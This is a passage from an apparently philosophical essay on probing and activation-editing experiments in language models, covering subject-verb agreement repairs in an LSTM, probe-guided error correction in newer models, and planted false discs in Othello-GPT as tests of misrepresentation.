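| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
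| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |

PGD scored 0.47 on Llama, and the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.47 for it on Pythia. HDMI also did well on most of the other grammatical tests, but on one that used sentences with a displaced phrase, it scored 0.63 on Llama while FGSM scored 0.96. AlterRep's ranking on BERT did not hold on Pythia, where it was less reliable than FGSM. Evidently, a method's score on one model does not reliably predict its score on another.

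HDMI has a more basic problem as a test of use. It makes "are" more likely by construction, so that increase can't be evidence that the model uses the subject's number. Khorasani and colleagues therefore judge the edits by validation probes instead of by what the model writes. Their experiment reverses the others by changing the model's preferred verb and then checking whether a probe classifies the subject as plural. It usually does, which suggests that the probe and the model rely on similar directions near the output.

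### "The subject is plural" or "write a plural verb"

An experimenter who uses a counterfactual intervention to test for content assumes that a state has the content it does because it supports the right counterfactuals. On this view, an activation represents the subject as plural if putting the model into that state makes it do what it should do with a plural subject. This resembles Millikan's focus on the consumer of a representation, here the later layers, but it leaves out the history that gives her consumers their functions. The test depends only on what the later layers would do now, and the experimenter uses their knowledge of English to decide what the model should do.

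More than one content can support the same counterfactuals. Canby and colleagues edited the activation at the verb's position. In a grammatical sentence, the subject is plural exactly when the verb is, so a probe trained there with the label "plural subject" would be identical to one trained with the label "plural verb next". At the last layer, where the only remaining step is to score words, "plural verb next" seems the better description. The state would then be closer to an instruction to write a plural verb than to a report about the subject. HDMI can change the subject probe's output just by raising one verb's score above another's, which fits this reading.

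Edits to earlier layers, or to the subject's own position, can better separate the two. So can edits to a property that the model never outputs, such as clause boundaries in BERT. The relative-clause experiment is therefore stronger evidence about content than its modest effect might suggest. If changing a clause boundary changes the verb in a way that depends on which noun is singular, then the later layers must be combining the boundary with other information.

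The method also assumes that properties can change one at a time. AlterRep leaves everything outside the probes' directions unchanged, and Ravfogel and colleagues treat this remainder as all the other aspects of the word. But the properties of a sentence aren't independent. If we make the subject plural in "This boy with the keys", the word "this" no longer fits, and the edited activation belongs to a sentence nobody would write. For the relative clause, it's hard to find any sentence with the same words in which the missing verb really is inside the clause. The later layers may still handle the edited states sensibly, but we can find that out only by observing how they behave. Swapping in activations from real inputs avoids some of this difficulty, but it also changes whatever else differs between the inputs.

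### Probes that check probes

Amnesic probing and its successors were a response to the complaint that a probe's success doesn't show what a model uses, so checking them with more probes may seem circular. Canby and colleagues interpret the validation probe's output as the degree to which the activation encodes a value for the model, which is the inference from probe to model that the critics rejected. Using neural networks as validation probes makes the problem worse, because a more expressive probe's accuracy is more likely to reflect the probe itself, as Davies and Khakzar warn.

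Defenders can point out that the validation probes were trained on separate data without the obvious confound, and that they often disagreed with the probes that guided the edits. INLP removes everything its own probes can use to detect number, yet the validation probes could still detect it. Linear validation probes also ranked the methods in the same order at each layer. We usually check instruments this way. A second thermometer can reveal that the first is faulty, even though both are thermometers.

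Checking an edit with a second probe works less well when both probes share a fault. If BERT stores more than one copy of grammatical number and both probes read a copy that the later layers ignore, an edit can get a perfect completeness score without affecting the verb. A low score shows that some decoder can still recover the old value. Even when the score is high, a decoder we didn't try might still recover it.

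The better reply is that, among the six methods, edits with higher reliability generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, and those effects were measured without a probe. This reply could be circular too, because the effects support the reliability scores only if BERT uses number for agreement, and Canby and colleagues don't assume that it must. But for this task there is a separate reason to think it does, since no model could choose the right verb 98.62 per cent of the time without using the subject's number in some form. Agreement can therefore serve as a known case for calibrating the method, much as boiling water does for a thermometer. Whether the calibration holds elsewhere has to be tested, and AlterRep's fall from 0.83 on BERT to 0.49 on Pythia is a reason to repeat it for each new model. We don't know beforehand that a model uses a property such as whether it takes a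 statement to be true, so for such properties there may be no known case to calibrate against.

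## Repairing agreement errors as a test of misrepresentation

In most of the experiments on BERT, researchers took sentences the model handled well and made it fail by deleting or reversing grammatical number. To test for misrepresentation, researchers instead start with a sentence the model gets wrong, set the suspect property to its correct value inside the model, and check whether the output improves.

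Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues made repairs of this kind in *Under the Hood* (2018), five years before Harding proposed her three criteria. In her preprint, she treats such edits as approximate correcting interventions. They are approximate because they are guided by a single probe, while her definition requires the output of every plausible probe to move towards the gold label.

### The 2018 experiment

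The model was a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network), with 650 units per layer, that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates two lists of numbers, the hidden activation and the memory cell, and carries them forward to the next word. Three more lists, the gates, control what enters and leaves the memory cell. The LSTM can't look back at earlier words, so it can reliably choose the right verb form only if the hidden activation and memory cell still encode whether the subject is singular or plural when the verb comes.

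The task is harder when a noun of the opposite number, called an attractor, stands between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet are". Giulianelli and colleagues tested the LSTM on 41 sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and on nine nonsense variants of each, made by randomly replacing words with others of the same grammatical kind. The LSTM gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 78.1 per cent of the originals and 70.7 per cent of the variants.

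They then trained ten probes, one for each of the five lists in each layer, to predict at every word whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural. The training set was 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. On the second layer's memory cell, average accuracy across the words of a sentence was 0.91 when the LSTM preferred the right verb and 0.65 when it preferred the wrong one. On the first layer's memory cell, the averages were 0.76 and 0.58.

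Another set of probes, each trained at a single position, was applied to sentences in which the attractor always came three words after the subject. When the LSTM got the verb right, the attractor lowered the probes' accuracy only slightly. When it got the verb wrong, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, and fell below chance once the LSTM had processed the attractor.

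To repair the errors, Giulianelli and colleagues paused the LSTM just after the subject. They applied probes to the hidden activation and memory cell of both layers, measured how far the predictions were from the correct label, and moved the activations a small step (size 0.5) in the direction that reduced this error. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

| Sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net gain | Errors before |
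|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (41) | 78.1% | 85.4% | 3 sentences | 9 |
| Nonsense variants (369) | 70.7% | 75.6% | 18 sentences | 108 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages. The improvement on the original sentences is only three sentences, too few to support much by itself. The 18 variants are better evidence, though the nine variants of a sentence share its structure and so aren't independent trials. Most of the errors remained, though the LSTM may have come closer to the right answer on some of them, because accuracy changes only when its preference flips.

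One example was "An official estimate issued in 2003 ___". Before the edit, the LSTM's scores were −5.698 for "suggest" and −5.753 for "suggests". Afterwards they were −6.436 and −5.691. These appear to be natural logarithms of probabilities. If so, the plural was about 6 per cent more likely than the singular before the edit, and the singular was about twice as likely as the plural afterwards. Almost all of the change came from the wrong form becoming less likely. The sentence has no attractor, so a distracting noun can't have caused the error.

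The edit also made probes more accurate at later words, in some cases by a growing margin, and the improvement spread to the gates, which the edit did not change directly. On a small corpus, the LSTM predicted words about as well with the edit as without it. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their probes pick up features the LSTM uses. The experiment supports this conclusion about use better than it supports a claim about misrepresentation.

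### Missing, weak and reversed information

Giulianelli and colleagues describe the failures in two ways. When discussing the readings below chance, they write that the LSTM's states contain "no information anymore" after the attractor. In their conclusion, they write that the information appears to be "stored wrongly" from the start of the sentence. Only the second would be misrepresentation, because a state that contains no information about the subject's number can't be wrong about it.

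Accuracy below chance suggests that the information is reversed. If a probe is right on 30 per cent of sentences, the opposite answers would be right on 70 per cent. When singular and plural are equally common and errors are spread evenly between them, both accuracies correspond to about 0.12 bits of information, and only an accuracy of 50 per cent corresponds to none. But accuracy needs to be well below chance to be strong evidence of reversal. Some test sets in the first probing experiment may have had as few as 50 sentences, which would give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an accuracy of 45 per cent would be weak evidence.

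An average can also hide very different cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives the correct label these probabilities on four sentences the model gets wrong:

| Case | Probability of the correct label | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | about 2, by luck |
| Mixed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 |
| Weak | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 4 |
| Reversed | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |

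An accuracy of 50% is consistent with both the first and second rows. We would need the probe's probabilities for each sentence to tell the two apart, but Giulianelli and colleagues report only accuracies.

Harding's test has the same problem. A correcting intervention only has to move the proxies closer to the gold label, so raising the probability to 0.95 counts as a correction in every row. If the output then improves, her definition implies that the activation misrepresented number, even where it carried no information about number or weakly favoured the correct label. Her distinction between misrepresenting a property and not representing it doesn't help, because it applies to the whole task, not to an activation that is uninformative on a single sentence. A simple remedy would be to require the proxies to favour a wrong label before the edit.

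The 2018 repair might not meet that requirement, because the edit was made at the subject, while the probes' readings fell below chance several words later. In the first probing experiment, the probes did best at or just after the subject and at the verb, even in sentences the LSTM got wrong. Their average on those sentences was 0.65, so they probably read most of the subjects correctly, and in many cases the edit would have strengthened a correct reading. Perhaps the LSTM encoded the subject's number weakly, the attractor overwrote it, and a stronger signal would have survived. That would explain the errors, but the activation at the subject would never have been wrong. A more direct test would edit the state just after the attractor, in sentences where the probe reads the wrong number.

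Even a clearly reversed probe reading doesn't settle what the state represents. An attractor always differs in number from the subject, so after a singular subject and a plural attractor, the state could be misrepresenting the subject as plural or correctly representing the last noun as plural. This is the disjunction problem again, which Landau and Keren think any theory of representation has to face in machine learning. Following Shea, they answer that a system's states can acquire content as it learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. The LSTM's training provides such a history. When the LSTM succeeds despite an attractor, probes can still read the subject's number afterwards, and that number helps explain the success, while the last noun's number does not. This favours the view that the state misrepresents the subject, provided that the LSTM encodes number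 in the same way when it fails.

The state might also be about the coming verb. The probes' labels were the number of the main verb, and a sentence entered the failing set because the LSTM later preferred the wrong form. A probe that perfectly detected which form the LSTM would prefer would therefore score zero on that set. Its low score would result from how the experimenters sorted the sentences and would not explain why the LSTM went wrong.

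### What a successful repair leaves open

The experimenter needs the gold label to make a correcting edit, and in an agreement task the gold label determines the right verb. So if later steps respond to the edited directions at all, accuracy should rise whether or not the state was wrong before. The extreme case is an edit next to the output. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, repaired 99 to 100 per cent of errors in eight models by adding, at the last block, the difference between the output weights of the right and wrong words. This was only a check on their code, and nobody would take it as evidence about what the models had represented.

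The LSTM edit is less open to this objection because it was made several words before the verb, and its effect had to last through those words. But the LSTM could have carried it forward as a prediction of a singular verb, without representing anything about the subject. We could check this by testing whether the edit also affects other words that depend on the subject's number, such as "itself" and "themselves" later in the sentence.

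The edit may also have helped by changing some property other than number. As Harding points out, an edit that follows a probe's gradient can change what the activation encodes about other properties. For instance, it might mark "estimate" more strongly as the subject, so that the LSTM retains a number it had already encoded correctly. The check on ordinary word prediction would detect serious damage but not a helpful side effect like this one.

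Several controls would narrow the possibilities:

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of that size helps | Random edits of equal size | Random edits repair far fewer errors |
| The edit helps agreement whatever number it encodes | Edits towards the wrong label | Right verbs become wrong |
| The edit fills a gap | The probe's probabilities before the edit | The probe favoured the wrong label |
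| The edit works through another property | Probes for other properties, before and after | Their outputs barely change |
| The edit just supplies the verb | Other words that depend on the subject | They change as well |

Giulianelli and colleagues don't report results for random edits or for edits towards the wrong label. The lack of random edits is less serious than it seems, because they measured accuracy on the whole test set, including sentences the LSTM already got right. Random edits might correct some errors where the LSTM was nearly undecided, but they should cause about as many new ones, so we wouldn't expect accuracy to rise overall.

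Sentences the model already gets right allow two further checks. An edit towards the gold label should leave the verb correct, and if it doesn't, the edit is doing damage. An edit towards the wrong label should produce an error. If that error resembles the model's natural errors, with similar probe readings at the words between the subject and the verb, we have much better reason to think the natural errors have the same cause. Net accuracy alone doesn't show either result.

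### Internal states and errors in newer models

Like LSTMs, transformers make agreement errors. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that next-word prediction transformers reliably reproduce human attraction effects when the distracting noun is in a prepositional phrase. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that models may rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general agreement rule. If a model matched the verb to the nearest noun in some constructions, its errors there might not involve a false representation of the subject, because it wouldn't be using any representation of the subject to choose the verb.

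Recent work on errors mostly concerns other tasks, and often finds the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They chose 800 sums so that the model got about half of them wrong, and trained probes on the activation at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the answer. In the last few layers, probes predicted the model's own digit about 92 per cent of the time and the correct digit over 90 per cent. Since the model got about half the sums wrong, the second figure implies that the probe found the correct digit for roughly 80 per cent or more of the sums the model got wrong.

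The probe might have been doing the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers being added, which they did with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. Probes for the answer did well only in much later layers. If the answer probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available, unless the early layers store the digits in a form that makes addition hard to learn. Sun and colleagues' more modest interpretation is that the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model itself may fail to decode fully.

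They also used probes to flag suspect steps in word problems and asked the model to redo them. This corrected up to 11 per cent of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong. The technique is useful, but it doesn't test for misrepresentation, because asking the model again doesn't set any property of the activation to its correct value.

Two other studies compare internal states with outputs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only trials where a model had named the wrong value. In one condition the probe found the right value 73.9 per cent of the time, about 37 times chance. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected corrupted intermediate values that the model's stated confidence did not reflect, though the study stresses that a probe can read a state successfully without predicting behaviour. When a state carries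 the right value but the model answers wrongly, the error is better described as misuse than as misrepresentation. But a probe's success doesn't show that later layers could have read the value.

Sometimes the right answer can be read from a model's outputs, without looking inside it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The gap between their scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones well (0.887), even though their answers were often unreliable. For example, a model might favour "yes" by 3 points for every valid conclusion and by 1 point for every invalid one. It would always answer "yes" because its cut-off is too low, but a cut-off of 2 points would separate the two groups. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes clearly beat output-based measures on only one dataset,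 TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On ordinary question answering, the two did about equally well.

Ravulapalli and colleagues come closest to a repair test on newer models. Each prompt lists eight pairs, each made up of an entity and an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the entities. The pairs change on every trial, so the model can't answer from memorised facts. Fourteen models made enough errors to analyse. On the trials they got wrong, a linear probe found the right action about 32 per cent of the time on average, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. When the list stayed the same and only the question changed, the probe's answer tended to change to match the new question, so it wasn't just detecting which words were present.

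In a harder version with six pairs and 256 interfering tokens, they edited the activation h at the end of the question:

h ← h + 0.5 ‖h‖ u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and u is the unit vector pointing from the average activation for the action the model named to the average for the action the probe found. If the two actions are the same, there is no edit. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Random edits of the same size repaired 2 to 18 per cent of errors. Edits towards the correct action repaired 18 to 100 per cent, depending on the model, and preserved every right answer because the formula gives an edit of zero when the model is already right.

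The experiment also includes an accidental wrong-label control. On some trials the model was right and the probe was wrong, so the edit pushed the model towards a wrong action. This turned between 3 and 36 per cent of right answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. Together with the random edits, this is good evidence that the direction of the edit matters.

These repairs are weaker evidence of misrepresentation. Editing activations towards the probe's answer repairs an error only when the probe already reads the correct action, in which case there is little misrepresentation to correct. Either the model misused a correct state, or its later layers read the state differently from the probe, which would make the probe a poor proxy for those layers. Editing towards the correct action could correct a misrepresentation, but that action is also the word the model has to produce, so the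 edit may simply supply the answer. Failed repairs can also be uninformative. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even editing towards the correct action fixed only 18 per cent of errors, which suggests that activations at the edited layer and position had little control over the output.

Other attempted repairs have failed. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a probe could separate correct from incorrect reasoning, but that replacing states with those from a correct attempt, or blending them in, lowered accuracy. The study concludes that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. But the replacement also brings in everything else about the other attempt, which breaks Harding's control condition, and that disturbance could explain the failure. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which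 pushing activations along a probe's correctness direction did not consistently raise accuracy either. In both cases, the probed property was whether the model's own reasoning was correct. A state that accurately registers an error is not a misrepresentation, so there was no false value to repair.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, explicitly separates what probes can decode from whether replacing internal states can recover a correct decision. It tests decoding first, and does not treat the probes' success as evidence that a model has solved the task internally.

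*Unsure but Certain* (2026) offers a better candidate for misrepresentation. It studies a diffusion language model, which refines many words of a text together. Given a corrupted problem, the model apparently turns it into a different, coherent problem and solves that one. It was highly confident in all 232 of its errors. Taking one problem for another sounds like misrepresentation of the prompt, and the study reports that an intervention on the hidden state supports this account. Yet the model could often reconstruct the original problem when asked. An edit would count as a repair only if it restored the original problem in the state that produces the answer and improved the answer as a result.

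### Whether representation requires the possibility of error

If a model can fail while its internal states are correct, misrepresentation can't explain all failures. This bears on whether misrepresentation should be one of the criteria at all. Harding follows Shea in holding that correct representation helps explain a system's successes and misrepresentation helps explain its failures. She adds that researchers explain language models largely to understand their failures, presumably so they can correct them.

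Yetman drops the criterion, and none of his four conditions (information, exploitability, robust behaviour and a causal role) concerns error. He holds that together they are sufficient for representation, but takes no position on whether they are necessary. To be exploitable, information must be able to guide behaviour in a way that fits the state's content, so a map that is useful only for soaking up spilled milk doesn't qualify.

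His main argument against the criterion uses the map of Toronto held the wrong way round. The same representation can support either robust success or robust failure, depending on the procedure that uses it, so failure doesn't require misrepresentation. He also describes a map that shows only the highways correctly. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so misrepresentation needn't lead to failure.

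The second map shows a limit of Harding's test. Correcting its side streets wouldn't help a driver who never uses them, so by her definition the map doesn't misrepresent them on that task, even though it draws them incorrectly. She can reply that her definition is relative to a task and that the correction would help on another route, but Yetman objects to that relativity too.

But Harding's criterion requires only that a state *could* be wrong, and both maps meet it. We blame the lost traveller and not the Toronto map because the map is accurate, and we call the second map mostly wrong because we compare it with the streets. Both judgements assume a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on whether the journey succeeds. Yetman's argument is stronger against the claim that misrepresentation by itself explains failure, and against defining misrepresentation by improved output.

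In a note, he raises the further worry that a criterion requiring possible error would seem to exclude knowledge, which is a representational state even though nobody can know something false. But Harding's criterion applies to a pattern of activations across many inputs, so a state that amounts to knowledge on one occasion can belong to a type that is false on others. For example, a belief that today is Tuesday may be knowledge one week and mistaken the next.

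Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call the misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes. They are looking for states that play the role of beliefs, which they judge by their own standards, and a state that represents whether a sentence is true can already assign it the wrong value. They add that testing whether a model uses such a state also involves switching these values, as in experiments that plant errors in a model.

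Herrmann and Levinstein are right that the possibility of error follows once we know that a state represents truth. Before we know that, the criterion is still useful, because it rules out accounts on which a state represents whatever triggers it and so can never be wrong. Switching a value from true to false also doesn't explain any error the model makes on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein also expect a model that moves from false beliefs to true ones to generally get better at its tasks. Testing this would require correcting a false belief the model already had, which is what Harding's correcting intervention is meant to do.

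## Othello-GPT and the planting of a false board

A repair corrects an internal state that may have caused a wrong output. An experimenter can also do the reverse, by taking a model that is right, making one of its internal states false, and checking whether the output goes wrong in the way one would expect from the false state. The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello-GPT, a small model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue games of Othello and described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

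### A model that receives only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose three adjacent squares in a row are empty, white and black, in that order. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, Black would trap nothing there, and the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc along another line. To know which moves are legal, a player therefore needs to know the current colour of each disc, which may have changed several times since it was placed.

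Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model has eight layers, activations of 512 numbers each, and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

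They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers, in per cent. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

| Network | Linear probes | Neural network probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

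*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry about the last column that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. If the activations merely preserved the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board from that list. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this. But an untrained network may preserve the moves in a less readable form, so Li and colleagues also needed to edit the activations.

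### Planting a false disc

To plant a false disc, the researchers changed an activation in small steps until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's top predictions. The score is the number of illegal moves among those predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them.

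Over 1,000 positions, the average score was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's unedited predictions scored against the same altered boards. Since the two lists are equally long, each illegal move in the model's list takes the place of a legal one, which makes two errors. With an average of 0.12, the list must have been exactly right for at least 94 per cent of the boards.

Another 1,000 altered boards were ones that no sequence of legal moves could produce. On these, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This helps to rule out the possibility that the edit made the activation resemble one from another game, which the model then continued, because no legal game leads to these boards.

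The edit had to cover several layers, and editing five worked best. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc on C4 back to its true colour, and the false colour lasted only once later layers had been edited too. When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probes decoded the new board but the predicted moves still suited the old one, presumably because too few layers remained to work out new moves. This suggests that the edits did not simply supply the answer, since an edit that did so should work best next to the output, as the edits along a model's own output weights did in the agreement experiments.

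The planted disc also does better than most grammatical edits on Harding's control condition, because the output is itself a partial check. Which moves are legal depends on discs all over the board, so an edit that scrambled many other squares would usually have produced the wrong list of moves. A test of "is" against "are" has only two possible answers, so a damaged activation could give the expected one by luck. Li and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for disturbing the probes' readings of the other squares, as Harding later recommended, but it did not clearly help. In that trial, the average was 0.22 errors without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it.

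Li and colleagues set a square to a false value and could predict which mistakes the model would make as a result. Some of the resulting moves are illegal in the real game but legal on the board that the edited activation encodes. This is good evidence that the state can be wrong, which is all Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires. Undoing the edit would count as a correcting intervention, so the planted state also meets her definition of misrepresentation. But as in the example of the two smiling faces, a planted error doesn't explain the mistakes the model makes without the edit, so we still don't know whether those illegal moves come from a wrongly encoded square. A repair test could address this. The version trained on championship games would be a good place to start because its top prediction is illegal 5.17 per cent of the time.

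### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded from the failure of their linear probes that Othello-GPT encodes the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained probes on the same model but labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. This change raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent. The best neural-network probe had reached 98.7 per cent with the old labels.

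A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If m is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then

m = c × t, and therefore c = m × t

Suppose the activation records m and t as separate values. A linear probe can read m directly, but it can't recover the colours, because no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. The same problem arose in the example of subject-verb agreement. A neural-network probe can compute the product, so it can recover the colours. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either set of labels into the other, so the two sets carry the same information.

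The choice of labels can therefore decide whether the model passes. Garg shows how much is at stake in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which compares a probe's accuracy with a "floor", the accuracy that simple facts about the input already allow. For Othello, the floor comes from a classifier that knows who placed each disc and when, but never works out which discs changed colour. It was right about 80 per cent of the time. Garg then calculates how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

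(accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | neural network | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | linear | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did, which may be why the neural network's accuracy is lower here. The first row matters most because it shows that an experimenter who used colour labels and followed Harding's provisional advice to use linear probes would find nothing in Othello-GPT beyond a record of who played where. With the other labels, a linear probe finds almost the whole board.

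The new labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports near-perfect edits with linear directions.

Edits at a single move can't show whether the model represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". If black is to move, turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours", and it makes the same moves legal. Over successive moves, however, a disc that stays black alternates between "mine" and "yours", so the direction that corresponds to black at one move corresponds to white at the next. It would be strange to say that this direction means "black". A consumer-based theory also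 favours "mine" and "yours", because the rule for legal moves concerns only one's own discs and the opponent's, and the later layers don't need information about which player is called black. Nanda and colleagues add that some attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier positions, attend only to one's own past moves or only to the opponent's.

They take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They also doubt that there is always a fact about which encoding is the linear one. A unit whose value is the squared distance between two objects could be called a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation. In Othello the rules happen to favour one description, but other labels also have some success. Probes can detect which discs have just changed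 colour, and subtracting that direction cut the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* starts without labels and uses a method that searches for recurring patterns in the activations, but the experimenter still has to name what it finds. The paper describes some of these patterns as "tile stability".

### One case for several theories

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions for representation set out in several theories, with Othello-GPT as their main case study. They use the accurate probes to argue that the model satisfies informational theories, and the edits to argue that its representations have causal powers, as Jerry Fodor required. Fodor also required representations to take part in sensible reasoning. To meet this requirement, Goldstein and Levinstein cite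 the model's success on new and impossible boards as a sign of a world model, an internal stand-in for how some part of the world works. They cite the missing opening in reply to the charge that language models only memorise.

They are careful about the third step, pointing out that the rules of Othello work like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others, so a model of them may fall short of a model of physical causes. It is also easier to show that Othello-GPT meets each theory's condition than to settle what the theories disagree about. An informational theorist can accept "black", "mine" and "just flipped" as contents of the same activation, since it carries information about all three. A theorist who looks to the consumer has reason to prefer "mine". The experiments support the claim that Othello-GPT represents something about the board on either theory, but what it represents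 depends on the theory.

Structural theories are a notable gap in the Othello work. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have the structure these theories require, but their evidence concerns colours and directions rather than Othello.

### What a map of the board would need

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the finding to coming across a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of your Othello game. Anyone would infer that whoever laid out the seeds was keeping track of the game. But accurate probes don't show that the activations are arranged in a grid, as the seeds are. The probes could be perfect even if the model stored the 64 squares along 64 unrelated directions, which would record the state of every square without preserving the layout of the board.

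On Cummins's view, relations among the parts of the representation should mirror relations among the squares. Li and colleagues have some evidence of this. They treated the weights of each square's probe as a point in space, plotted the points, and joined those for neighbouring squares. The result looked somewhat like the board for the trained models, and like a jumbled version of it for the untrained network. They suggest that the shape may just reflect correlations between neighbouring squares, and leave the question for future study.

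Shea requires that the system exploit the correspondence, so even a perfect grid wouldn't be enough. Othello-GPT could have separate machinery for each line of squares, and then it wouldn't matter whether the directions for neighbouring squares lay close together. To test this, an experimenter would have to disturb the arrangement while leaving each square readable, and see whether the predicted moves got worse.

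A structural theorist could also look for a correspondence over time. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the thing to be understood is the game's dynamics, a fixed rule that turns a board and a move into the next board. On this view, changes between the model's internal states should mirror changes between boards. Accurate probes after every move show that the states match the boards throughout the game, but not that the model computes each board from the previous one. Nanda and colleagues note that the transformer can't update the board by repeating one step for each move, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. A planted disc could also help test how the states change. After changing one square, we could add another move and check whether the discs that flip in the model's next state are the ones the move would flip on the false board.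 Li and colleagues edited only the latest position and looked only at the model's predictions for the next move.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned highly similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier work. The similarity makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to one network. But as Landau and Keren argue about models in general, agreement between models is still covariation, and it doesn't show that any of them uses the arrangement of features they share.

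### Many local rules

An attempt to reverse-engineer the model led to a more sceptical reading. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, presents evidence that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. Under one such rule, roughly, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the model counts B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is wrong whenever B4 or C4 is "mine", but later layers usually correct the error. The probes' readings of a square often rise and fall from layer to layer, as we would expect if the model were adding up imperfect rules.

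The report found something similar in the step from board to moves. Single units in layers 4 to 6 almost perfectly detected about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Silencing such units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move they support by an average of 1.5 per cent and hardly affected other moves. The researchers doubt that the model also has a single compact algorithm, but they can't rule it out.

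In the comments on the report, several readers reply that a parallel network could hardly work any other way. The usual method updates the board one move at a time, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence. A transformer with eight layers must do much of this work at once, and when a layer finishes the board for one move, it is too late for the same layer to use that board for the next move. Even an ordinary program for checking legal moves looks like a long series of local checks when it runs on a processor.

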